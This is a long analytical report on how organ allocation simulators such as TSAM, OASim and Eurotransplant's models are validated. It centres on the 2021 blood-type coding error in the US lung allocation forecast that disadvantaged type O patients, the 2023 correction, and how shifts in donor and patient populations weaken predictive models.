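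They do, however, use significance tests to compare policies. One of their case studies caps the extra priority that some Belgian patients receive. Under one version of the cap, an average of 14 of these patients became too ill for a transplant. The average under the current rules also rounds to 14, yet the difference was significant at the 5% level. The test shows that the simulator's results differ very slightly between the two policies, but it can't show whether results in Belgium would differ.

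### The 2017 change in lung allocation

Until November 2017, US policy offered donated lungs first to patients in the donor's local service area. These areas had historical boundaries that had little to do with how far a lung can travel. After a court order, the OPTN replaced them on 24 November with a circle of 250 nautical miles (about 460 km) around the donor's hospital. Researchers and policymakers had relied on TSAM for years before Lehr and colleagues used this change to make the first comparison between its projections and what happened after a policy change.

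They ran TSAM under both rules and compared the results with what happened in the year before the change and the year after. The rates are per 100 waitlist-years, where one waitlist-year is one patient waiting for one year.

| | Local area first | 250-mile circle first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants, predicted | 137.5 | 137.0 | −0.4% |
| Transplants, observed | 206.9 | 202.5 | −2.1% |
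| Deaths, predicted | 13.6 | 12.8 | −6% |
| Deaths, observed | 15.8 | 16.7 | +6% |

Observed transplant rates were about 50% higher than predicted, and death rates were 16% higher than predicted before the change and 30% higher after it. Much of the gap came from old data. The simulated patients had been on the list between July 2009 and June 2011. The court order required an immediate change, so the registry had no time to update them. Only 18% of the simulated patients were 65 or older, compared with 31% of the real patients of 2016 to 2018. The share with restrictive lung diseases such as pulmonary fibrosis had grown from 43% to 56%. The number of lung donors rose by 41% between 2011 and 2018, partly because of the opioid epidemic, and machine perfusion made more lungs usable.

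TSAM's design also keeps simulated deaths low. If a patient who actually died on the waiting list accepts a simulated offer before the date of death, the program counts a transplant instead of a death.

Lehr and colleagues put little weight on the levels, because the registry built TSAM to compare policies with each other. They conclude that TSAM reliably predicted the effect of the policy change, since it forecast no meaningful difference in overall transplants or deaths and none appeared. The small changes in observed deaths were within the margin of error.

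This is weak evidence for the simulator. The number of lung transplants depends mostly on the number of usable lungs, and both simulations used the same donors, so the overall transplant rate could change little. A program that ignored geography, or a person without a program, would also have predicted no change.

The predictions for particular groups were more informative, because there TSAM did forecast a difference:

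| Group | TSAM's prediction for transplant rates | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive lung disease | Slight rise | No rise |
| Obstructive lung disease | Slight fall | No fall |
| Lung allocation score of 50 or more | Rise | Similar before and after |
| Centres doing more than 75 transplants a year | Rise | No significant difference |
| Centres doing fewer than 10 a year | No change | Fall |

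The lung allocation score was the priority score then in use, with higher scores meaning higher priority. In this table, a forecast of "no change" for everyone would have matched or beaten TSAM in every row. TSAM did best in the group with scores of 60 or more, where it predicted a 15% rise and the observed rate rose by 11%, but the observed rise was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

The failures are not conclusive either. One year of data on each side of the change can be too little to reveal a modest effect, and the smallest centres had only 152 patients between them. The observed figures also reflect everything else that changed between the two years. The OPTN had revised the lung allocation score in 2015, after which very high scores became less common, so TSAM may have modelled the new geography well but applied it to an outdated set of patients. Running it again with the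 patients and donors of 2016 and 2017 would have helped separate these explanations.

An earlier check of the registry's liver simulator, LSAM, was harder to pass because transplant rates did change. It concerned Share 35, a 2013 policy that gave patients with MELD scores of 35 or more access to livers from a wider area. According to Lehr and colleagues, LSAM correctly predicted the direction of the change in transplant rates, but predicted too few transplants and too many deaths.

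### The US registry's principles

The registry, formally the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), has since recommended how researchers should run such studies. *Principles for simulating the organ allocation system* advises starting from a specific question and building the parts of the simulator to answer it. For example, a study of patients with high MELD scores should check whether the score affects acceptance. Researchers should then test each part separately as well as the whole simulator. The test results limit what they can conclude, and they should have less confidence in a simulated scenario the further it departs from the recorded system.

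The editorial applies these principles to a study by Blandon and colleagues, who adapted LSAM to newer conditions. LSAM's public files cover 2013 to 2016. Blandon and colleagues added more donors but kept the old donor mix and waiting list, even though DCD and older donors had become more common. They also changed the acceptance model so that centres took more DCD livers and refused more of the early offers. The editorial objects that they gave no reason for the size of these adjustments. It recommends fitting a new acceptance model to recent data and comparing any assumed drop in acceptance with the drops that followed real policy changes.

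The criticism is fair, but it applies in part to the registry's own practice. The registry varies only the policy, because it can't predict how centres' behaviour will change and because changing several things at once makes results hard to interpret. In effect, it assumes that behaviour won't change, and that assumption also needs to be justified.

The registry now uses a newer program, OASim. *SRTR Simulation Study Process Overview* (Pyke, Weaver and Wood, 2024) describes what happens after an OPTN committee asks for a study. Staff write an analysis plan, translate the proposed policy into a form the program can read, prepare the patient and donor data, and fit the acceptance model and other parts. A second person reviews all the code. Preparation alone can take several months.

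Simulators can be checked in two ways, and a simulator can pass one check while failing the other. Verification tests whether the program does what its designers intended. OASim's companion tool produces single match runs so that staff can inspect the ranking directly. Similarly, Eurotransplant's developers required their liver program to reproduce the exact order of 500 real match lists. Verification matters because a wrongly coded policy can still give plausible totals, as a blood-type error in TSAM's 2021 lung simulations showed. Validation tests whether the results are close enough to reality for the question at hand.

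Pyke and colleagues also say that the registry prefers evidence that needs no simulation, when it is available. For instance, analysts can reorder past match runs under the proposed policy and see who moves up. This method can't predict deaths, but it doesn't depend on an acceptance model.

### The 2024 kidney and pancreas validation

In 2024 the OPTN's kidney and pancreas committees were planning a new points system and wanted to know whether it would leave more organs unused. The registry's previous study could not answer this because it included only donors whose organs were transplanted. In *KIPA2024_01 Simulation Analysis Report*, Weaver, Wood and Pyke (2024) therefore tested whether OASim could predict unused organs without its other predictions becoming less accurate.

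The study used records from March 2020 to March 2023. It randomly assigned 60% of donors to fitting the models, 20% to testing each model on its own and 20% to testing the whole simulator. It compared nine versions of the simulator, eight of which could leave organs unused. Some versions predicted before any offer whether a centre would use the organ, while others kept offering it until it had been refused 100 or 1,000 times. Some also accounted for differences between centres and for how far down the list the offer had gone.

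Ten runs varied the order in which donors arrived. Four reshuffled the real arrival dates, three drew dates from the record with repeats allowed, and three spread arrivals evenly over the period. For kidney patients who had actually received a transplant, the program looked for stand-ins of the same sex and similar age who had waited at least 80% as long. If it found fewer than ten, it assumed the patient would have stayed on the list until the end of the period. This rules out death during that time, so it will tend to understate deaths among unusual patients.

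The version of the kidney simulator that came closest to what happened allowed for differences between centres and for the offer's place in the queue, and stopped offering a kidney after 1,000 refusals. It slightly overestimated how many kidneys were used, but mostly got the differences between types of donor right. Weaver and colleagues chose this version by comparing graphs by eye, using the same donors on which they reported its performance. A version chosen this way usually owes a little of its fit to chance, so it may fit new data somewhat less well.

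For pancreases, no version of the simulator, with or without unused organs modelled, reproduced the record well on most of the committee's questions. Small numbers probably contributed to the poor match, since the simulated donors supplied 15,120 kidneys but only 733 pancreases. Weaver and colleagues advised the pancreas committee to evaluate its policies by other means. This advice makes the kidney result more credible, because it shows the registry was willing to reject a simulator.

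The kidney version's good fit hides a weakness. It predicts acceptance partly from how many patients and centres have already had the offer, and a new policy changes who they are, so being the 50th patient on the list may imply something different. The registry had previously left the offer's number out of its models because the meaning of that number had shifted between policies. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that including such information helps to predict which kidneys go unused but also ties the simulator more closely to the policy that the committee wants to replace.

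### Eurotransplant's liver and kidney simulators

Eurotransplant has validated two simulators in more numerical detail. The liver simulator covers 2016 to 2019. In *The ETKidney simulator*, De Ferrante, Laguna Goya and colleagues (2025) tested the kidney simulator on data from April 2021 to January 2024, with 4,326 donors and nearly 24,000 patients. Both teams ran their simulators 200 times under the rules in force at the time, using real donors on their real dates. The table shows selected results.

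| | Simulated average (middle 95% of runs) | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Liver** | | |
| Transplants | 6,415 (6,398–6,432) | 6,418 |
| Deaths on the waiting list | 1,636 (1,582–1,690) | 1,686 |
| Deaths, MELD 6–10 | 123 (113–134) | 110 |
| Deaths, MELD 31–40 | 505 (467–542) | 546 |
| Deaths, emergency or combined-organ patients | 123 (103–142) | 169 |
| Transplants in Belgium | 1,122 (1,098–1,142) | 1,067 |
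| **Kidney** | | |
| Deaths on the waiting list | 1,146 (1,122–1,165) | 1,140 |
| Deaths in Hungary | 128 (121–135) | 144 |
| Kidneys from donors under 65 given to patients with antibodies against at least 95% of donors | 101 (87–114) | 121 |
| Kidneys from donors aged 65 or over given to patients under 65 | 228 (192–261) | 178 |

The near-perfect total for liver transplants means little, because the developers included only donors whose livers were transplanted. Total deaths are more informative, and the recorded figure falls just inside the range. But the total is close partly because the simulator produced too many deaths among the healthiest patients, which offset too few among the sickest, including 27% too few among emergency and combined-organ patients.

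De Ferrante and colleagues traced part of this to a simplification. In their program, a patient who accepts a liver always receives it, but in practice centres sometimes cancel, for example because the patient has become unstable or a biopsy of the liver looks bad. Eurotransplant may then give the liver to the first nearby centre that responds. This happened to 241 livers in the four years. Centres had first accepted 83 of them for emergency or combined-organ patients or patients with a priority score above 30, but only one of the 241 eventually went to such a patient. The developers left these cases out because they make up less than 4% of transplants and follow no fixed rule. That seems acceptable for many questions, but less so for a policy aimed at the most urgent patients.

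The kidney simulator matched deaths in every country except Hungary. It kept too many kidneys close to the donor. Among kidneys from donors under 65, 9% too few crossed a border. It also gave too few kidneys to patients with antibodies against nearly all donors. The developers link that error to January 2023, when Eurotransplant introduced the virtual crossmatch, a computer comparison of a patient's known antibodies with the donor's tissue type. The simulator's acceptance model for these kidneys was based on decisions made before 2021. The change in laboratory practice apparently made the model inaccurate for this group, even though the ranking had not changed.

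For kidneys from donors under 65, this was a harder test than the liver simulator's, because the acceptance model had to predict decisions made after those used to fit it. The developers fitted the liver acceptance model to offers made between 2012 and 2019, including those from the test period.

Doctors at Eurotransplant and its kidney committee considered the kidney simulator's errors small enough for it to be useful. Whether they are small enough depends on the size of the effect being studied, as the Belgian liver study illustrates. Nearly half of Belgium's liver patients receive exception points, which give them higher priority than their blood results would. Most of these points increase every 90 days, and doctors worried that other patients were losing out. De Ferrante and colleagues simulated several reforms, the most far-reaching of which lowered the starting points and slowed their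 growth.

Over four years, this reform produced 20 more transplants and 12 fewer deaths among patients without exception points. Patients with exception points had 17 fewer transplants. The study's rounded averages add up to 10 more patients with exception points, and 13 fewer without them, who died or left the list because they were too ill or had cancer. Overall, about three fewer patients had these outcomes over the four years.

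The simulator's error on one of these outcomes is larger than that. Under the current rules, it simulated 14 patients with exception points becoming too ill for a transplant (range 8 to 17), but the real number was 20. Comparing two simulations removes an error that affects both equally, but if the simulator underestimates how quickly these patients deteriorate, the error will grow when a reform makes them wait longer. The study is good evidence that the reform would shift livers towards patients without exception points, but much weaker evidence that fewer people would die overall.

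### When centres change which offers they accept

Even a simulator that perfectly reproduces results under the old policy can be wrong about a new one, because two different acceptance models can fit the same history. Suppose a list has two patients, one urgent and one stable, and the old policy always offers organs to the urgent patient first. Centres accept 40% of these offers. When they decline, they accept 20% of the offers that then go to the stable patient. Centres may be keener to accept for urgent patients, or they may be keener to accept the first offer, whoever it is for. Models based on either explanation reproduce the record exactly, but they predict different acceptance rates if a new policy puts the stable patient first.

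| Share of livers going to | Old policy, both models | New policy, if urgency drives acceptance | New policy, if position drives acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patient | 40% | 32% | 12% |
| Stable patient | 12% | 20% | 40% |

No amount of data from the old policy would show which explanation is right, because that policy never offered a liver to the stable patient first. Real lists are less rigid, so analysts can partly separate the two explanations, though least well where the old policy was strictest.

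Centres may also change their behaviour in response to the policy. A doctor whose patient has moved up the list may refuse a mediocre organ and wait for a better one, and a centre that starts receiving offers from further away may refuse more of them. Weaver and colleagues write that the assumption that behaviour stays the same is "likely not true in practice", and that the damage depends on how much the policy changes and what information the acceptance model uses.

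When Eurotransplant's liver study replaces the MELD formula with a revised one, it likewise assumes that centres would treat a given score the same way under either formula. But the old scale runs from 6 to 40 and the revised one from 1 to 36, so the same number can describe patients with different risks.

Eurotransplant's kidney data include an example of such a shift. In March 2021 it changed how it places kidneys from donors aged 65 or over when nobody on the normal list accepts them. Many more of these kidneys then left the normal process. The increase was so large that de Ferrante and colleagues discarded the earlier lists for these donors when they modelled how soon kidneys leave the normal process. A simulator fitted before March 2021 would have contained the old pattern, and a check against the old policy would have confirmed that pattern.

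Simulating extremes is a partial remedy. In the methods notes to their report, Weaver and colleagues suggest running a travel-related policy under three acceptance models: the historical one, one that strongly favours nearby organs, and one that doesn't. If a policy looks better under all three, its advantage doesn't depend on guessing this part of centres' behaviour correctly. If the ranking of policies changes, the committee knows that it depends on how strongly centres are assumed to favour nearby organs.

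A stronger test would use a past policy change. Analysts would fit the simulator only to data from before the change, run it under the new rules and compare its predictions with what happened. De Ferrante and colleagues wanted to test their kidney simulator under different rules but could not, because Eurotransplant's kidney rules have changed little since the 1990s. The United States has had more changes. Weaver and colleagues compared simulated and recorded kidney use before and after March 2021, when the OPTN introduced a 250-mile circle for kidneys. But they fitted their models to a random sample of donors from the whole period, which included decisions made under both policies. If the models were fitted only to the earlier decisions, the same comparison would test how well they predict kidney use under a new policy.

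## The US lung score and the error in its simulation

In May 2021 the US registry used TSAM to forecast how a new lung policy would affect patients of each blood type. The policy began on 9 March 2023, and three months of data showed that the forecast for the largest group had the wrong sign. The registry published its forecast before the policy took effect and the OPTN published the results afterwards, so outsiders can follow how a programming mistake shaped a national policy.

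### How the score works

Under the old system, the match software sorted lung patients into groups and ranked them by lung allocation score within each group. For example, one group was patients with the same blood type as the donor within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital (OPTN 2024, the network's one-year monitoring report). A patient just outside that circle came after everyone inside it, even if they were sicker. The new system, continuous distribution, has no groups. It gives each patient a Composite Allocation Score (CAS) out of 100 for each donor, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

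| Attribute | Weight | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year on the waiting list | 25 | Curve, with more points for shorter survival |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | Straight line |
| Blood type | 5 | Steep curve |
| Antibodies against possible donors | 5 | Same steep curve |
| Height | 5 | Same steep curve |
| Under 18 | 20 | All or nothing |
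| Has been a living organ donor | 5 | All or nothing |
| Distance, for its effect on travel costs | 5 | Straight-line segments |
| Distance, for its other effects on efficiency | 5 | Curve and straight-line segments |

The rating scale turns each attribute into a number between 0 and 1. The software multiplies each number by that attribute's weight and adds up the results. The two survival predictions come from models fitted to data on past patients. The weights are partly value judgements. Valapour and colleagues (2022) describe several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers how much people value each factor from the choices they make.

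The scale for blood type turned out to matter most. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, the OPTN's later proposal to correct the score, sets out how it worked. If x is the share of donors whose blood type rules them out for a patient, then:

rating = (100ˣ − 1) / 99

Type O patients can't accept lungs from half of all donors, so their rating was 0.091, which gave them 0.455 of the 5 points available for blood type. The Lung Transplantation Committee, which designs the policy for the OPTN, wanted one curve for all three biological attributes, with the biggest boost for patients who are hardest to match. Someone whose antibodies rule out 99% of donors gets nearly 4.8 points. But no blood type rules out more than half of donors, so nobody could receive more than a tenth of the points for blood type.

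A type O patient therefore had an advantage of 0.41 points over a type A patient. The old system had generally offered type O lungs to type O patients first. Under the new one, a type A patient who scored half a point higher on the other factors would get the offer first. Half a point is very little, given that a committee member later described a two-point difference for medical urgency as clinically significant.

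### How the designers searched for weights

OPTN committees had usually chosen policies by trial and error, simulating a few options, discussing the results and requesting more. The kidney policy of 2014 took a decade and more than 30 simulated options. For lungs, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and UNOS tried to map the options systematically. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describe the method:

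1. They drew 10,000 random sets of six weights, each adding up to 100%. They ran every set through the 2015 version of TSAM 20 times, using patients and donors from 2009 to 2011, and averaged 47 outcomes, including deaths, distances and differences in transplant rates between groups.
2. For each outcome they fitted a function, made up of straight-line pieces, that predicts the outcome directly from the weights. On sets of weights held back from the fitting, these functions explained between 85% and 99% of the variation.
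3. They asked an optimisation program for the weights that minimise one outcome, such as deaths, while keeping others within chosen limits. With such simple functions this takes seconds.
4. They ran the chosen weights through TSAM itself to check the answer.

Repeating the third step with a different limit each time produces a trade-off curve. On the curve for deaths and distance, deaths fell as the weight on placement efficiency (the two distance attributes) was reduced, but cutting it below about 10% saved few additional lives. To find the worst case for children, the team took each weight for being under 18 and found the other weights that gave children the fewest transplants. A weight of 10% preserved children's existing access, and the benefit levelled off between 15% and 20%, although informal analysis at UNOS had suggested 30%. The committee adopted 10% for placement efficiency and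 20% for children.

This improves on trial and error because a committee can discuss how many deaths it would accept in exchange for shorter journeys instead of arguing about abstract weights. However, the high accuracy figures measure how closely the functions match TSAM. They do not measure how accurately TSAM simulates the transplant system, and Papalexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits any bias in the simulator.

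They argue that the 10% weight keeps transport distances close enough to current ones for the predictions to be reliable. With that weight, their simulation gave a median distance of about 175 nautical miles, but the real median after the launch was 353. Before it decided, the committee also had the registry's own simulation, which used newer patients and donors and gave a median of 353.

### The forecast for type O patients

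*Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant* (Wey, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports the simulation that contained the error. It compared the old rules with six versions of the new score, using patients and donors from 2018 and 2019. Under the version that the OPTN adopted, simulated waiting-list deaths over two years fell from 435 to 260, and type O patients' simulated share of transplants rose from 45.6% to 51.1%. The table shows the forecast transplant rates per patient-year on the waiting list.

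| Patient's blood type | Donors the patient can use | Old rules | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 1.54 | 1.85 |
| B | 62% | 1.84 | 1.43 |
| A | 86% | 2.05 | 1.38 |
| AB | 100% | 2.52 | 1.62 |

The committee had considered giving blood type more weight to protect type O patients. According to Swanner, these results and an earlier MIT analysis persuaded the committee that the extra weight would give those patients too much priority. It dropped this safeguard partly because of a false forecast, but it added transplant counts by blood type to its monitoring plan.

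In the simulation of the new score, type O patients could receive lungs from donors of any blood type. But type O blood contains antibodies against the A and B markers on the tissues of donors with types A, B and AB, and these antibodies would attack the transplanted lungs. OPTN policy allows incompatible lung transplants for some children, since infants have few such antibodies, but otherwise the match software removes incompatible patients before ranking the rest. TSAM did not remove them when it simulated the new score. About half the patients on the waiting list had type O, so when they were eligible for every lung, they received about half the lungs.

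The error probably also exaggerated the forecast of lives saved. Of the 175 deaths that the new score avoided in the simulation, 118 were among type O patients, many of whom must have survived in the simulation on lungs they could not have received in reality. The MIT team's simulation had predicted that deaths would fall by about 20%, half the 40% fall predicted by the registry's. Papalexopoulos and colleagues treat the registry's study as independent validation of their results, but the two studies used versions of the same program, and the 40% figure came from the version with the known fault.

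It is unclear whether the MIT team's 2015 version had the same fault. Swanner writes that the team adjusted it in 2023 to correct the "blood type issue identified in the 2021 version". When the team drew its curve for deaths and distance, it required that differences in transplant rates between blood types not grow. They grew in practice, so the constraint did not protect type O patients, whatever the reason.

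### The first months

The overall results were good. OPTN (2023), the committee's minutes for 27 October, compares the six months after the launch with the six months before. Transplants rose from 1,387 to 1,543, and the number of patients who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 111 to 82. Deaths per patient-year on the list fell by 27.5%. More donors became available over the same period, so the score can't account for all of the improvement, but the results moved in the direction the registry had forecast. Median distance rose from 195 to 353 nautical miles, exactly as the registry had predicted. A simulator can evidently be right about one outcome and badly wrong about another in the same run.

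Type O patients did not share in the extra transplants. In July 2023 the committee received its first monitoring report, which covered the three months before and after the launch. Type O transplants had fallen from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood type had risen. Type O patients' share of all transplants had dropped from 45.8% to 35.4%, although they still made up about half the waiting list. The share of lungs from type O donors that went to type O patients had fallen from 86.3% to 67.5%, and the rest went to patients of other blood types, who could also have received lungs from donors of their own type.

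Type O patients were also no sicker than others when they joined the list, but they were sicker by the time they received a transplant. At a meeting that month, lung programme directors described growing queues of type O patients. Robert Reed of the University of Maryland told the *Chicago Tribune* that his programme's type O transplants had fallen by roughly half.

Registry staff then looked for the reason that the results differed from the forecast, and found the error in the simulation.

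### Checks that would have exposed the error

The most direct check is a table of simulated transplants counted by donor and recipient blood type. The monitoring report *Lung Continuous Distribution* (Weiss and Weibel, 2024) includes such a table for real transplants, and the count for every incompatible combination is zero. For the 2021 simulation, the same table would have shown type O patients receiving lungs from type A donors. A programmer could also have made TSAM stop with an error at the first incompatible transplant.

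Even without that table, the published results contained warning signs. Under the new score, type O patients had the highest simulated transplant rate of the four blood groups, although they can use the fewest donors. An advantage of less than half a point in 100 was supposedly getting them lungs faster than type AB patients, who can use any donor. The new policy also removed the old priority for identical blood types, so the committee could have asked how this would lead to more transplants for type O patients.

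Counting donors would also have raised suspicion. Half of the lung donors in 2019 had type O blood, and type O patients can receive lungs only from these donors. They could therefore receive about half of all transplants only if almost no type O lungs went to other patients. All six versions of the new score gave them more than 51%. Slightly different donor figures could explain the small excess over half, but the old system had been giving about one type O lung in seven to patients of other types.

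Input-output validation, the standard check that a simulator reproduces real results under the current policy, would probably have missed the error. Under the old rules, TSAM gave type O patients 45.6% of transplants, close to the real share. The error seems to have affected only the code for the new score, which had no real results to compare with. The code for a new policy therefore needs its own tests, such as inspecting single match runs, which OASim allows.

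How the error got through the registry's and the OPTN's reviews is not public. The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) reports that the American Society of Transplant Surgeons asked for a full analysis and complained that the OPTN had buried the problem in the middle of its six-month report. The OPTN replied that its monitoring had worked as intended. It refused to release its root-cause analysis, saying that confidentiality encourages candour. That may be true within the organisation, but it also prevents other simulator designers from learning from the analysis.

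### The correction

The committee had new simulations within weeks. The MIT team ran them on its adjusted version of TSAM, because waiting for a newer simulator would have taken too long. The registry also reordered real match runs from March to July 2023 under each proposed scale, assuming that the patient at the same place in the new order would accept the lungs. Unlike TSAM, this method used recent patients and recent decisions by centres.

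Committee leaders considered 11 scales. The committee chose one that first divides each blood type's share of incompatible donors by the type O share, so that type O counts as 1, and then applies a flatter curve:

rating = (25ʸ − 1) / 24

Here y is the rescaled share. Type O patients now received the full 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB still none. The advantage of a type O patient over a type A patient rose more than elevenfold, from 0.41 points to 4.70, although the official weight stayed at 5%. The committee rejected a straight-line scale because its estimated median distance was 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the chosen scale.

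After two weeks of public comment, the OPTN's board approved the correction on 22 September 2023 (OPTN notice of the change, 2023). It took effect on 27 September, 11 weeks after the monitoring report and more than six months after the launch.

Weiss and Weibel compared three periods of about 90 days: the last under the old rules, the last under the original score and the first under the corrected score.

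| | Old rules | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants, all blood types | 667 | 736 | 739 |
| Transplants, type O patients | 306 | 320 | 357 |
| Type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86.4% | 76.6% | 88.8% |
| Type O patients on the list during the period | 838 | 949 | 954 |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years, type O | 255 | 216 | 243 |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years, type A | 329 | 422 | 452 |

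Type O patients received more transplants than under the old rules, but more of them were waiting, so their transplant rate per patient was slightly lower. Type A patients did much better than before.

The middle column also shows that monthly type O transplants had begun to recover before the correction, rising from 85 in the first full month of the original score to 114 in the last. One likely reason is that patients who were passed over became sicker and gained urgency points. Centres also requested exceptions that raised individual patients' scores. Part of the harm therefore shifted from fewer transplants, which monitoring could easily detect, to patients being sicker when they finally received lungs.

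### What the later evaluation found

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared 2,803 adults on the list in the six and a half months before the correction with 2,759 in the same length of time after it. They tried to imitate a randomised trial of the two scores by adjusting for each patient's survival predictions, blood type, height, antibodies and transplant centre.

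After the correction, the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%), from 40% to 52% of the rate for comparable type A patients under the original score. A large gap remained. Lyden and colleagues note that the score was never meant to equalise the rates, since medical urgency and expected survival can outweigh blood type.

They then estimated what would have happened if the corrected score had been in use from the start. They applied the later transplant rates to the earlier patients and scaled the rates to keep the total number of transplants the same. Type O patients would have had about 58 more transplants and 4.6 fewer deaths, while patients with types A and B would have had 4.8 more deaths. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105, so on this estimate the error shifted deaths towards type O patients without increasing the overall number.

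The estimate of deaths is indirect. Recorded deaths did not change significantly for any blood type. The final mortality model used only the two survival predictions, so all the differences between blood types come from the change in transplant rates. The authors call this part exploratory and say they can't separate the effect of the correction from other changes over time. Results were similar when they compared only the first four months of each period, which makes a late rise in type O donors a less likely explanation but doesn't address the improvement already under way before September. The authors work for or with the registry that made the error, and Valapour was a co-author of the 2021 forecast.

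Other estimates of the harm are hard to compare because they cover different periods or use different baselines. The OPTN estimated that there were roughly 35 fewer type O transplants in the first three months than it would have expected. A University of Colorado team calculated a loss of 138. Lyden and colleagues' figure of 58 is the difference from the corrected score, which still favoured other blood types, so it doesn't measure the whole loss relative to the old rules.

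The correction also unintentionally narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter candidates. Before it, a candidate 175 cm tall received a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of one 160 cm tall. Afterwards the ratio was 1.42, although the points for height hadn't changed. In an additive score, changing the points for one attribute alters how much the others count in practice, so a test limited to the group that a change is meant to help will miss some of its effects.

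### What a second simulator adds

Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic have since built another simulator, COMET-Lung. Cleveland Clinic's *New transplant simulation model framework addresses limitations of current models* compares it with TSAM on the type O share of transplants:

| | Old rules | New score | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAM | 45.6% | 51.1% | +5.5 |
| COMET-Lung | 45.1% | 37.1% | −8.0 |
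| Observed | 46.5% | 39.0% | −7.5 |

COMET-Lung came very close, but its developers validated it partly on the six months after the launch, when the fall in type O transplants had already happened. Developers who know the right answer can keep adjusting a program until it gives that answer, and will look harder for mistakes when it doesn't. The TSAM figure was a forecast made before the outcome was known, so its failure and COMET-Lung's success did not come from equivalent tests.

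Any simulator that accounted for blood types would have had a good chance of getting the direction right, so COMET-Lung's advantage on this question may not come from tuning. The result therefore supports the view that the fall was predictable in 2021 with the data available, but it is weaker evidence that COMET-Lung will correctly predict the effects of the next policy change. For 2018 and 2019, COMET-Lung reproduced transplant rates almost exactly (1.25 per waitlist-year, compared with an actual 1.26) and slightly underestimated deaths, but it overestimated median travel distance (202 nautical miles, compared with an actual 165).

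### The 2026 emergency change

The longer distances had drawbacks that the trade-off curves had represented only as miles, flights and money. In the first six months, the median number of transplant programmes that organ procurement organisations had to notify before one accepted the lungs rose from 4 to 10. In October 2025 HRSA reported that allocation out of sequence, in which a procurement organisation bypasses patients on the match run, had risen since the score came in. On 20 November the OPTN's board voted to change the weights through its emergency procedure.

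HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes a new score that raises placement efficiency from 10 points to 15 and replaces the two earlier scales with one based on distance. Every other attribute loses about 5.6% of its weight, so each survival prediction drops from 25 points to 23.6 and blood type from 5 to 4.7. HRSA expects the change to shorten journeys, simplify logistics and improve compliance with the match order, but not to eliminate out-of-sequence allocation.

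The evidence for the change is limited. HRSA calls its analyses preliminary and reports a correlation between the new score and the rise in bypassed patients. It also describes out-of-sequence allocation for other organs, so the lung score is unlikely to be the only cause. Its public summary includes no forecast of deaths.

The registry had simulated a 15% weight for placement efficiency in 2021. Compared with 10%, it shortened the median distance from 353 to 283 nautical miles and raised deaths over two years from 260 to 269, with overlapping ranges. The distance forecast deserves some trust because the one for 10% was accurate. The forecast for deaths is a poor guide to the risk because it comes from the simulation with the blood-type error, and the other weights and the distance scale were also different.

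The Lung Transplantation Committee unanimously opposed the change. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, committee members feared that more of the most urgent patients would die on the waiting list, and initial modelling pointed to higher mortality among high-risk patients. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) criticised the lack of evidence and the use of the emergency procedure, which allowed the board to act before the usual public comment.

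Clinicians raised more specific objections in comments on HRSA's page. The directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital wrote that older patients with fibrotic lung disease, who already lose points for expected survival after a transplant, may depend on lungs from further away. Neeraj Sinha pointed out that nobody had published an analysis of how the original score, the correction and the new cut together affect type O patients. An anonymous transplant physician argued that the OPTN should have enforced the existing rules, and said that out-of-sequence allocation had already fallen to its earlier level, but gave no figures. RT Magazine describes a study in the journal *CHEST* that modelled the change and found that policies emphasising distance push hard-to-match patients, including those with type O, further down the list.

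The timing alone makes the case for skipping prior consultation weak. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the vote. In 2023 the OPTN needed only 11 weeks to simulate the type O correction, consult the public and put it into force. In its notice that the change is in effect, HRSA repeats the aims of shorter journeys and better compliance. The emergency weights apply while the same proposal goes through the ordinary policy process, and in May and June 2026 public commenters repeatedly asked the board to restore the old weights.

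## How changes in donors and patients weaken models fitted to past data

The fault in the lung forecast was a programming mistake that a check in 2021 could have found. A model that is accurate when it is finished can also become inaccurate later, because donors, patients or treatments have changed. Livers from DCD donors are the clearest current case. Giorgakis, Ziogas and colleagues (2026), in *Transplantation of older DCD livers in the machine perfusion era*, report that these livers rose from 7.4% of the US deceased-donor supply in 2016 to 43.2% in 2025. Most now also spend time on a pump, which very few did before 2021.

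### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the population or practice that produced a model's data and the one in which people use the model. Let x be the characteristics of a patient and a donor, a the decision whether to transplant, and y the outcome, such as whether the new liver fails within a year.

| Name used here | What changes | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
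| Mix shift | How common each type of patient or donor is | P(x) | More donors are over 60 |
| Outcome shift | What happens to the same patient with the same donor and decision | P(y given x and a) | Perfusion makes the same liver less likely to fail |
| Policy shift | Who joins the list, gets offers and appears in the records | P(a given x), and which cases enter the data | Centres accept livers they used to refuse |

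Suppose a model correctly predicts that 10% of livers from standard donors and 20% of livers from higher-risk donors will fail. At first, 80% of donors are standard. Later only half are, and then perfusion cuts the true failure rate of the higher-risk livers to 12%.

| | Original mix | New mix | New mix with perfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk donors | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Average predicted failure rate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
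| Average actual failure rate | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| Error for higher-risk donors | None | None | 8 points too high |
| C-statistic | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The change in the mix of donors raises the average but leaves every prediction correct. It also increases the C-statistic slightly, because a more varied set of donors is easier to separate. A difference in C-statistics between two years or two countries is therefore poor evidence that a model has got better or worse.

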